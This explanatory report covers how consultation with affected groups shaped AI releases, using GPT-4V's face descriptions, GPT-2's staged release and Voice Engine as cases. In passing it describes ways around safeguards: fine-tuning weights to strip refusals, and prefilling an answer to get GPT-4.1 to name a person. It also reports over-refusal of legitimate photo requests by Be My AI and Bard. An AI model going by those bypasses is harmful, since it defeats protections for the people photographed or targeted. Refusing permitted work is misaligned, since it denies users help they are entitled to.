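# Consulting Affected Groups After an AI Model Is Trained: Does It Change the Release?

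## What a consultation can still change once a model is trained

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and public bodies that buy or build it, sometimes consult outsiders before putting a system into use. The outsiders give their views, but the company or public body makes the decision. Some belong to an affected group, meaning people whose lives, work or rights a system affects whether or not they use it. Others are expert advisers, asked for their knowledge. Consultation often begins after the model already works, when the developer has paid for the training and settled much of what the model can do. The remaining questions mostly concern release scope, meaning who gets access, to which functions, in what form and under what conditions.

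### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose model into six stages that overlap in practice. In the first, developers and data workers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and try to filter out harmful material. The second is pre-training, the initial round of training. An algorithm runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

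Mistakes from these two stages are hard to put right later. If a group asks after pre-training for its photographs or writings to be taken out of the model, the developer can fully do this only by training again. "Unlearning" methods try to avoid retraining by making a finished model forget selected knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that these methods tend to obscure the knowledge rather than remove it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best of them. Filtering the data before training is more robust. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can block malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

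Fine-tuning, the third stage, is a shorter round of training that shapes the model's behaviour. Developers show the model good answers or reward the outputs that people prefer, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specification. This takes a lot of human labour but only moderate computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model for about $10,000. Developers can therefore afford to act on a late request about behaviour, such as a request that the model stop giving a certain kind of medical advice.

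The developer next builds the model into a product, adding a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. GPT-5, for example, is a model inside the product ChatGPT. Most of these added parts sit outside the weights, so the developer can change them in a finished system without repeating the pre-training. After release, the developer monitors the system and updates it, often through more fine-tuning, which does not repeat the pre-training either.

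### Release as a scale

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, based on systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022. For years, people had argued about release as a choice between "open" and "closed". Solaiman, a researcher at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, argued that each step towards openness makes outside audits and community research easier but risks harder to control. Later versions also use a range of levels but divide it differently. The table compares the 2023 levels with those in the 2026 safety report and shows what the developer still controls at each one. An API (application programming interface) lets other software send requests to a model.

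| Level in Solaiman | Level in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Fully closed | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | No separate level | The date and extent of the next step |
| Hosted, through a website or app | Hosted | Functions, filters, rules, who may log in |
| Cloud or API | API to the model; API to fine-tuning | The same, and how much each customer may use |
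| Downloadable | Weights only; weights, data and code with use restrictions | Nothing in copies that people already hold |
| Fully open | Fully open | Nothing in copies that people already hold |

The newer list sensibly no longer includes staged release, which describes timing and can end at any of the other levels. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the same gradient with a red break where release becomes irreversible. Without that break, the gradient suggests that a developer can move back as easily as forward.

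*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) extends Solaiman's earlier work by separating release, which makes something available, from access, which depends on whether people have the money, skills and documentation to use it. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000, not counting servers. A simple chat window on a closed model can reach far more people. A developer might therefore grant an affected group's request for openness and still release something the group has no means to run.

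All these versions describe the developer's choices. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators administer tiers based on a user's purpose, but it is only a proposal.

### The choices that remain

A developer can decline to release a finished model, but this may give objectors less than they hoped for, because the company can still use the model for its own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that public scrutiny often prompts companies to fix released products, but that the public has nothing to scrutinize when the use is internal.

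A consultation can also delay a release. In a staged release, a developer gives access in steps, with time between them to study effects. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners. The time needed depends on the question, and Solaiman notes that serious research on social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

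A developer can also limit access to chosen partners. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave organisations it had selected early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) records that external researchers had to use public models instead. Or the developer can offer hosted access, running the model on its own servers without releasing the weights. Offering hosted access and publishing the weights are separate decisions, even when they happen close together. Moonshot, a Chinese company, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A consultation could have affected one date without changing the other.

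A developer has finer controls within a hosted service. It can fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests. Filters can catch what refusals miss, but someone has to decide what counts as harmful. The filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, mainly stopped sexual images and let violence and gore through. Solaiman also warns that filters on sensitive topics can block whole identity groups, which is a good practical reason to consult those groups before setting one. Usage rules, licences and caps on the number of requests restrict what customers may do. Accounts let the developer enforce such rules against individuals and set an age limit. Regional limits are blunter, since closing a service in a country at war may keep propagandists from using it but also shuts out everyone else there.

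Finally, the developer can withdraw what it has released. Meta took down the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days, after people outside the company pointed to risks such as disinformation.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or release the weights later. Releasing the weights is irreversible, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy stored elsewhere. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and the developer's corrections help only those who choose to install them. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI's set of recommendations for developers, adds in a note that the original developer will in effect be unable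 to shut down systems that others build on released weights.

Any consultation that could affect a model's weights must happen before they are published. A leak can bring that deadline forward. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked twelve days later. Releasing a model in stages at least leaves time to reconsider. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Objections could still have affected the release at each stage before the last.

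### What counts as consultation

User testing and red teaming can be mistaken for consultation. In user testing, people try a product so the developer can learn where they get stuck, but nobody asks them whether the product should exist. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a catalogue of 131 participatory AI projects, includes a project only if documents show a way for outsiders to influence decisions, and leaves out user testing that gives them no such influence. In red teaming, hired experts search for safety failures. A red teamer who gets a model to produce bomb-making instructions has shown the developer something about the model, but may have no stake in the outcome. Partnership on AI lists red teaming, consulting affected users and feedback channels as separate practices.

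Unsolicited feedback, meaning protests, complaints or petitions that the developer did not ask for, can be very effective. Gilman's *Democratizing AI* describes how tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn learned in 2019 that their landlord planned to replace their keys with facial recognition. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and the landlord dropped the plan without ever consulting them. In shared decision-making, outsiders have part of the decision-making power, through votes or a veto. Gilman, a law professor, does not count technology companies' advisory councils as public participation, because they do not empower the communities that AI affects.

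That objection has a long history. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, sorted the ways in which American officials involved poor residents in urban programmes. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to one of them, Model Cities. The ladder has eight rungs, and a rung's height depends on how much power citizens have over the result:

1. Manipulation
2. Therapy
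3. Informing
4. Consultation
5. Placation
6. Partnership
7. Delegated power
8. Citizen control

Arnstein classed the bottom two rungs of her eight-rung ladder of citizen participation as non-participation, the middle three as "tokenism" and the top three as citizen power. Consultation, the fourth rung, means surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings, and on its own offers "no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account". Placation, the fifth, gives citizens advisory seats on boards and committees, while officials keep the right to decide. An AI company's standing panel of advisers would fit there. Consultation in the broader sense means any arrangement in which the deciding body keeps the decision, so it includes both rungs.

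Writers on AI have adopted Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation with little change. *The Right to AI* (2025) places AI users on the informing or consultation rungs at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) puts user surveys and one-off consultations on the same middle rungs, which the ladder classes as tokenism, unless they come with enforceable rights. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues replaced the rungs with a range from consulting people to letting them own the project. They applied it to 80 papers whose researchers called their work participatory. Most of those researchers had consulted people on particular settings and made the main design decisions themselves.

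The ladder measures formal power, however, and people on a low rung can still have influence. In Arnstein's example from Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Although the residents had no vote, they and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead of giving lessons. Arnstein also conceded that real life might need 150 rungs and that neither officials nor citizens form a single bloc.

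### Four questions about influence

If a consultation's rank on a ladder of participation cannot settle whether it mattered, the evidence has to come from the particular case. That evidence should show what the documented plan was before the consultation, what the consulted people asked for, what changed, and what other causes were at work.

The first question is often the hardest to answer. Without a dated plan, a developer can present any cautious release as a response to feedback, and outsiders cannot check the claim. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks now make companies give their reasons for going ahead with a release, but companies can do this without mentioning who objected. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that laboratories publish a register of decisions for every release, which would help much more.

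Requests also need careful reading, because people tend to ask for what they believe they can get. Arnstein describes repeated surveys in which poor mothers asked most for small playgrounds. Most had answered without knowing their options, and might have chosen differently had they known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, a developer that asks only about filter settings will get answers about filter settings, and those answers cannot show that people wanted the model released.

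An invented case shows why the fourth question matters. A company has trained a model that translates between doctors and patients. On 1 March, its managers write a plan to publish the weights on 1 June. In April they consult forty hospital interpreters, who ask the company to withhold the weights and serve only hospitals that keep a human interpreter on call. On 1 June the company opens a hosted service to twelve hospitals, all with an interpreter on call, and publishes no weights. It publicly thanks the interpreters.

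On 20 March, the company's own tests showed that the model sometimes dropped the word "not" from dosage instructions. The insurer then refused to cover a model that anyone could alter, and on 28 March the board voted not to release the weights. The company had already made that decision when the interpreters asked for it, so they can't fairly claim credit for it. They can fairly claim credit for the on-call condition, because it matches their request in detail, no earlier document mentions it, and neither the tests nor the insurer required it.

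Without the March vote, it would be harder to tell whether the consultation changed the release. The test results, the insurer's position and the interpreters' views would all have supported the same decision before the board made it, and any one of them might have been enough. Minutes of the meeting might show which argument persuaded the board, but a press release would not. A consultation can also have an influence that leaves no public trace. If the managers had privately meant to sell the service to pharmacies as well, and gave that up after hearing the interpreters, nobody could discover this by comparing the March plan with the June release.

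## GPT-4 with vision: blind testers and the description of faces

GPT-4 with vision, or GPT-4V, is the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model that accepts images as well as text. OpenAI finished training it in 2022 and began giving outsiders early access in March 2023. One of them was Be My Eyes, a company whose app has connected blind people with sighted volunteers by video since 2015. The company used GPT-4V to build a second service, Be My AI. A user takes a photograph, receives a written description that a phone can read aloud, and can ask follow-up questions.

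The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), OpenAI's account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards, describes a pilot in which nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested Be My AI between March and early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000 and was requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI wanted the pilot to inform how it released the model, so it was consulting the testers as well as having them try a product. One repeated request was to know what people looked like.

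### Why OpenAI hid faces

Be My AI described faces in its first months but had stopped by July. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester who runs an employment agency in New Zealand, found that the app was withholding these descriptions for privacy reasons. The New York Times reported this in an article that also ran in the Deccan Herald as *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*.

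OpenAI's main worry was that the model could identify people from their faces. It was trained on images and text from the internet, so it could recognise people who appear there often. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said that it could identify the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other employees. It might make up a name for someone who was only marginally famous. OpenAI also feared that it would misjudge a person's gender or mood. The system card adds the risk of bias, since earlier face-recognition systems had worked less well for some races. OpenAI noted that even a model that was equally accurate for everyone could do harm in some settings.

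Privacy law was a further obstacle. Illinois' 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to notify people in writing and get their consent before collecting their biometric data, according to the ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*. A blind person photographing a busy street cannot arrange that for everyone in the picture. Be My Eyes believes that describing a face without identifying anyone does not break the Illinois law, but a company that is wrong about this could owe large sums. Biometric Update's *Illinois business community fighting for further reform of biometrics regulation* puts the number of lawsuits under the act in the thousands, with claims worth billions of dollars.

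Other companies were also cautious. In July 2023, Google's chatbot Bard refused to discuss any picture of a person, and Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred faces, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*.

### How the descriptions came back

OpenAI masked the faces before the model processed the image, so it could change the policy without retraining the model. In September 2023 testers saw the policy change several times. Some recorded the changes in the comments under AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast page on a website for blind users of Apple products. On 8 September one reported that the app was describing faces again. On 11 September the app began to reject whole photographs as "sensitive content", including a family portrait that it had described a few days earlier. By 17 September it accepted some pictures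 of people and rejected others. Testers switched off their wifi and location settings to find out why, but found no pattern.

The comments on AppleVis also show what the testers had lost. A blind couple living in different countries had been sending each other selfies. A man had been going through old wedding and honeymoon photographs with his wife. Another tester got married that month, came home to find the wedding pictures blocked, and felt shut out of the conversation about them. The loss was also practical, because a photograph taken in public to find a sign or a doorway often has strangers in it.

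On 18 September, Be My Eyes supported the testers in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It wrote that without descriptions of faces, blind people had trouble checking their own appearance or enjoying family photographs and social media. It distinguished describing a face from identifying its owner, and said that it was talking only about description. This was shrewd, because identification was the part of the request that worried OpenAI most. Be My Eyes promised to pursue the matter with OpenAI, regulators and organisations for the blind, but warned that full descriptions might not be possible in the short term.

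The descriptions were back the next morning. Several AppleVis users reported their return on 19 September, as did David Redmond, who had been about to go live on a podcast about the loss and who wrote about the episode for the charity Vision Ireland. Be My Eyes had updated its privacy policy shortly before. When Redmond asked what had happened, the company's chief executive confirmed that the feature was working and pointed to the earlier statement.

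On 25 September OpenAI published the system card, and Be My Eyes announced that it would open Be My AI to all its iPhone users over the following weeks. In the system card, OpenAI said it was "designing mitigations and processes" to let the Be My Eyes product describe faces and people without naming them, although testers had already been getting these descriptions for almost a week.

### How much credit the testers can claim

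Comparing the earlier plan, the testers' request, the change and its other possible causes gives a good case that the testers influenced the release. The system card records what they asked for and gives the benefit to blind users as the reason for the change. Bryan Bashin, vice chair of Be My Eyes, later went further, saying that the feedback and data of 19,000 blind testers had "convinced OpenAI" to allow fuller descriptions (Be My Eyes, 2024).

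Both companies had an interest in telling the story this way. OpenAI could use it to show that its early access programme worked. Bashin was speaking at the launch of a scheme to supply AI developers with video from Be My Eyes, and the story showed what blind people's data could achieve. Neither account includes a plan dated before the pilot or minutes of the decision.

Without such a plan, it is hard to rule out that OpenAI would have restored the descriptions anyway. In July Agarwal said that the company was still working out how to deal with its safety concerns before a wide release, which suggests the masking was temporary. OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone, which made hiding faces less necessary. There may have been a legal solution too. On 18 September, the day before the descriptions returned, an AppleVis user who claimed to know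 some of the people involved wrote that the companies planned to switch the feature off only where the law forbade it. Be My Eyes did later exclude Illinois. If the user was right, work on the change had begun before the public statement, so the statement did not cause the change overnight.

The testers' months of requests probably did matter, though. OpenAI's promise covered one product, made for blind people, while its competitors were refusing to describe faces or blurring them for everybody. Legal and technical fixes made an exception possible, but the testers' requests explain why OpenAI chose this one.

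The testers only got back something they had already had in the spring. Some also wanted the tool to tell them who was in a picture, but OpenAI said only that it hoped to find a way "someday". Others wanted it to stop censoring adult images. One man had asked for more detail about a photograph of his wife in a bikini, and the app declined to protect her privacy, while she listened and laughed. The system card does not mention the complaint about censorship, so it is an incomplete record of what the testers asked for.

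### Errors, medicines and street crossings

The testers also found mistakes. Be My AI confidently told one of them about a dish that was not on the menu, and described buttons that did not exist on Mosen's remote control. OpenAI reports that such errors became rarer and less severe during the test, and that testers noticed the app getting better at reading printed text, but the company gives no figures.

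Be My Eyes warns users not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street, and never to use it in place of a white cane or guide dog. A user who doubts an answer can switch from the AI to a human volunteer. The testers' experience supports these warnings but is unlikely to be their only source, because Be My Eyes was already giving them to people in the pilot. Separately, medically trained red teamers found that GPT-4V could answer the same question about a medical image correctly one time and incorrectly the next. OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical function.

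### What the tools allow in 2026

The arrangement of September 2023 has largely lasted. According to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, a help page still in use in 2026, the tool describes pictures with faces but does not identify the people or give detailed information about them. It does not describe faces for users in Illinois. The page also still includes a warning not to use the tool on medicine bottles.

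The rules for ChatGPT are harder to establish. When GPT-4V launched, OpenAI had trained it to refuse to identify people, state sensitive traits such as age or race, or draw conclusions about a person that the picture could not support. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still declined to name Barack Obama in a photograph. It named him when the instructions gave permission and supplied the first words of the answer, so it could still identify him and had only been refusing to.

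OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban building face-recognition databases without consent, identifying people in public in real time, and using biometric data to infer sensitive attributes. They do not mention simply describing a face, and neither does OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, which lists ten limitations of the feature, including medical advice. Neither document therefore assures blind people who use ChatGPT directly that it will describe a face.

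The 2023 system card raised the question of whether visually impaired people should receive special consideration in such matters. The 2026 policies let OpenAI grant exceptions to particular partners, but their example is national security and law enforcement, and they do not mention accessibility.

### The people in the photographs

The system card describes no comparable exercise with the people blind users would photograph. Agarwal said in July 2023 that OpenAI wanted a two-way conversation with the public and would accept it if people wanted none of this technology. But passers-by had no organisation to speak for them, as the testers did, and could rely only on privacy law. Redmond welcomed the return of the descriptions but was uneasy about this. The tool had once told him a person's name without his asking. He pointed out that a taxi driver cannot refuse a guide dog, because society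 decided long ago that the blind passenger's right comes first. There is no such agreement yet on whether a blind person's right to a description outweighs a stranger's wish not to have their face analysed.

Researchers had already consulted both blind and sighted people for *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020). They had blind people try a camera that reported on nearby pedestrians, and asked sighted people what they would let it detect. The two groups mostly agreed. Blind participants cared most about where pedestrians were, how far away, and which way they were facing, and least about age. Sighted participants objected most to the detection of age and ethnicity. The groups still differed on some points. Around 30% of the sighted participants did not want the camera to tell a blind user whether they were looking at the user.

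In family photographs and on social media, blind people may well want the kinds of details that strangers on the street would withhold about themselves. One Be My AI user in *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) was pleased to learn from a picture that a friend was East Asian. Three others said that the tool had got someone's gender wrong. Another participant proposed that it should say "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman", which would tell blind users what a sighted person sees without guessing the woman's age.

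Names are more difficult. When Facebook developed automatic image descriptions for blind users, face recognition was among the features they requested most. The company at first held back to protect other users' privacy, but later named people who had opted in. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) warns that this can force sighted friends to choose between accepting face recognition and risking an unwelcome description, and that blind people may feel responsible for imposing that choice. The paper also notes that a name is of little use unless the blind user knows the person. The ban on naming therefore protects strangers, and blind users lose little by it. They lose more when it applies to friends and relatives, some of whom would gladly agree to be recognised.

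Blind people are also bystanders. The interviews in *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022) found that they face greater privacy risks than sighted people because they cannot see when a camera is pointing at them. Many interviewees still sympathised with disabled people who use cameras. Asking blind testers about being photographed, as well as about taking photographs, would have been an easy way to learn some bystanders' views.

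The Illinois exclusion protects bystanders less than it seems to. The law protects the person whose face a company scans, but Be My Eyes applies the exclusion according to where the user is. A blind woman in Chicago cannot get a description of her own face, even though she could consent to it. If she visits New York, a user there can photograph her and have her described. Vimeo, the video company, also withholds some AI features from Illinois residents, saying it cannot identify everyone in a video. In both cases the exclusion mainly protects the company from lawsuits.

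Be My Eyes has since given blind people more control over its data. In 2024 it stopped sharing users' photographs for AI training, except in tests for which users sign a separate agreement. The blind members of its board had a veto over the policy, but other people who appear in the photographs did not.

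## Voice Engine: a release cut back after talks with outsiders

The blind testers of GPT-4V wanted OpenAI to restore a function. In March 2024, by contrast, the company said that feedback from outsiders had led it to offer Voice Engine, a model that copies a person's voice, to fewer developers than it had planned. OpenAI had been experimenting with partial releases since 2019, when it held back most of its language model GPT-2.

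### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages and found that it could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, though it often took a few tries to get a good result. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. OpenAI withheld the full version, which had about 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and published one less than a tenth of that size.

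OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. It did not present the decision as the first step in a staged release. That idea came in May, in an update to the same page.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters released | Share of the full model | Outside involvement that OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Comments on drafts of the announcement |
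| May | 355 million | 23% | Partners in AI and security receive the two larger versions |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Four research institutions study this version and the full one |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | Findings from two of the four institutions |

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes the four institutions' work. Cornell University studied how readily people believe false news written by a language model. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after the model had been fine-tuned. All four were expert advisers. In May OpenAI had also provided an online form and invited contact from organisations that language models might affect, but its August and November posts do not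 report what any of them asked for.

The research gave OpenAI reasons both to wait and to go ahead. In one Cornell study, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although someone had hand-picked some of the GPT-2 samples. OpenAI wrote in August that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. By November, Cornell had compared the different model sizes, and people rated the credibility of the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size model's 6.72. OpenAI said this small difference made it "more inclined" to release the full version.

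The Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text generated by the full model, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI still released the model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

It is hard to find a step that outside views changed. The best candidate is OpenAI's shift, between February and May, from withholding the model to releasing it in stages. In those months it discussed publication with other researchers at a dinner it hosted with Partnership on AI. But when it explained the May release, it listed input from stakeholders and experts last among its factors and gave more attention to replication. It believed many others could already train a model as good as the one it was publishing.

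OpenAI kept to its schedule after May. It said in August that a partner's findings could still change its plan for the full model, but none did. In November it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had continued with its "original staged release plan", which dated only from May, to give the field a complete test case. The Cornell comparison is the only outside contribution that OpenAI publicly linked to the final decision, and it supported what the company already planned to do.

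Some researchers thought the staged release of GPT-2 was pointless because others could copy the model. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2, argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Large language models were the best tools available for recognising text they had generated. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for a staged release to help much, but thought it might set a useful precedent. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended the staged release on similar grounds, saying the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research.

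### A voice from fifteen seconds of audio

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022. The model reads text aloud in a particular person's voice and needs only a 15-second recording of that person. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text, allowing for different voices, accents and styles. To copy a new voice, it starts with random noise and gradually removes it until what remains closely matches how the person in the recording would say the words. OpenAI does not have to fine-tune the model for each speaker.

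Copying a voice takes no further training, so a customer who can supply a recording can copy anybody. By limiting customers to a menu of prepared voices, OpenAI could sell the model widely and still withhold its most dangerous function. In September 2023 it used Voice Engine to let ChatGPT speak, and in November it offered developers six preset voices. Professional actors recorded the samples for both products. Late that year OpenAI also began to test custom voices privately with a few partners.

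By then OpenAI had been talking to outsiders for months. Starting in summer 2023, it showed an early version to policymakers "at the highest levels" around the world and discussed the risks with them. But OpenAI was already preparing a product with preset voices before these talks began, having started looking for actors in May 2023, so the talks may not explain why the products that followed had only preset voices.

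### From a hundred developers to ten

At a briefing in March 2024, OpenAI told reporters that it would offer custom voices to as many as 100 developers, who would have to apply. On 29 March it announced only a small preview. About ten developers had access, according to *OpenAI previews new audio tool that can read text, mimic voices*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had scaled back the release after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives.

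The evidence of an earlier plan is unusually good because reporters heard about the 100 developers before OpenAI changed its mind. The company therefore could not have invented the plan later to look responsive. Outsiders have no comparable record of an earlier plan for GPT-4V.

The evidence about what people asked for is much weaker. The GPT-4V testers' complaints are public, but for Voice Engine the spokesperson named four kinds of people who had given feedback and did not say what any of them wanted. They probably did not all ask for ten developers instead of a hundred. Some may have wanted OpenAI to wait until after the American election in November, others to pay voice actors or to drop the product. OpenAI could have responded to any of these requests with a smaller preview, which might still have disappointed some of the people who made them.

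OpenAI had other reasons for caution. In January a fake phone call in President Biden's voice had urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primaries. In its announcement, *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI mentioned the election year and said that holding back was in line with its approach to safety and its voluntary commitments. The announcement did not mention the plan for 100 developers.

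These reasons don't easily explain the timing, however. The fake call and the election year were already known when OpenAI briefed reporters on the larger plan. OpenAI seems to have changed its mind within the month. The feedback is a plausible cause, but so are the reporters' reaction and an undisclosed worry among OpenAI's managers. OpenAI was still interested in the product. Just over a week before the announcement, it had applied to register "Voice Engine" as a trademark, according to Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024).

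It is also unclear how much of the feedback came from affected groups. The "creatives" may have included voice actors, who have a stake in a tool that copies voices. Policymakers and industry experts were more likely to be advising on other people's behalf. The spokesperson's list did not include people whom criminals target with cloned voices.

A commentator for GZERO Media objected that OpenAI did not need a limited test to understand the dangers. Criminals were already calling parents in voices that sounded like their children and asking for money. This is a fair criticism of the preview as a way of studying fraud. OpenAI had chosen partners it trusted and made them promise not to impersonate anyone without permission, so they were better able to show the model's useful applications and were unlikely to teach OpenAI much about how criminals would use it.

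### What the partners had to promise

The partners included several organisations that work with people who have trouble speaking. Livox, which makes communication devices for people who cannot speak, used Voice Engine to give its users voices that sounded less robotic and stayed the same across languages. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They could work from a video she had recorded for a school project because Voice Engine did not need hours of clean studio audio.

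Other partners had more ordinary uses. Age of Learning, an education company, made voice-overs for children. Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in languages such as Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. HeyGen translated its customers' videos while keeping the speaker's voice and accent.

OpenAI set four conditions for partners using Voice Engine. They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right, or build tools that let individual users create their own voices. They also had to get explicit, informed consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. OpenAI added an inaudible watermark to the audio so that it could trace recordings back to Voice Engine, and monitored how partners used the model.

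The ban on tools for individuals probably did the most to prevent abuse, because anyone with a stolen recording would have had to go through a responsible organisation to use the model. It also restricted people who were losing their speech. A patient could get a copy of her voice through a partner hospital, but Livox could not offer an app in which she made one herself. OpenAI described how such patients had benefited. It did not report asking them how widely it should release the model, though they had as much reason as anyone to want it released soon.

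OpenAI thought that any company releasing voice cloning broadly would need two further safeguards. The service should verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and it should keep a "no-go voice list" to block the creation of voices too similar to those of prominent people. OpenAI also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, since customers would remain exposed whatever OpenAI decided about its own model.

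In June 2024 OpenAI applied the same caution to GPT-4o, a newer model that could produce speech directly, and said that the general release would use only preset voices. OpenAI presented this restriction as consistent with its approach to Voice Engine and did not attribute it to any new round of feedback.

### Consent on tape

The wider release came almost 21 months after the preview. On 22 December 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) that more customers could now use what it called Custom Voices. Customers had to be "eligible", and had to ask their account director or the sales team whether they were. The announcement was aimed at businesses that wanted a distinctive voice for a customer support agent or a brand's avatar.

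In March 2024 OpenAI said that conversations with outsiders, along with the small tests, would help it decide whether and how to release the technology at scale. Salama did not report what OpenAI had learned from them. The only explanation given for the restriction is that it ensures safe use.

The rules are clearer in OpenAI's 2026 developer guide. A customer must upload two recordings to copy a voice. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed statement that begins "I am the owner of this voice" and consents to OpenAI making a synthetic version. OpenAI supplies the statement in 16 languages, and the request fails if the speaker departs from the script. The second recording is the sample to copy, which can last up to a minute. OpenAI's system rejects the request if the two voices do not match. An organisation can make at most 20 custom voices. In September 2026 OpenAI extended custom voices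 to a model that can listen and speak at the same time (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

The consent recording carries out OpenAI's 2024 proposal that services verify that speakers are knowingly adding their voices. It improves on the preview's rule, which required partners to obtain consent but relied on OpenAI trusting that they had. The guide does not mention a no-go list for prominent people.

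Any customer of OpenAI's API can also create a voice without a recording by describing it in words, such as a warm adult voice with an American accent. OpenAI tells customers not to ask for an imitation of a named person and warns that the voices may not be unique. A described voice could therefore resemble someone who never gave consent, although closely copying a chosen person would be much harder this way than with a recording.

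The consultation's influence on the consent rule is uncertain. OpenAI proposed the rule in the announcement that followed the feedback, which is consistent with an outsider having suggested it. But its partners already needed the speaker's permission, and a recorded statement is a fairly obvious way to check for it. At least one competitor used such a statement before OpenAI opened Custom Voices more widely.

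### What rivals sold in the meantime

Other companies could also copy voices. The people who faked President Biden's call had used technology other than OpenAI's, and Fortune reported in March 2024 that start-ups were already selling voice cloning. A year later, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested six voice cloning products for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and concluded that four lacked basic protection against copying a voice without permission.

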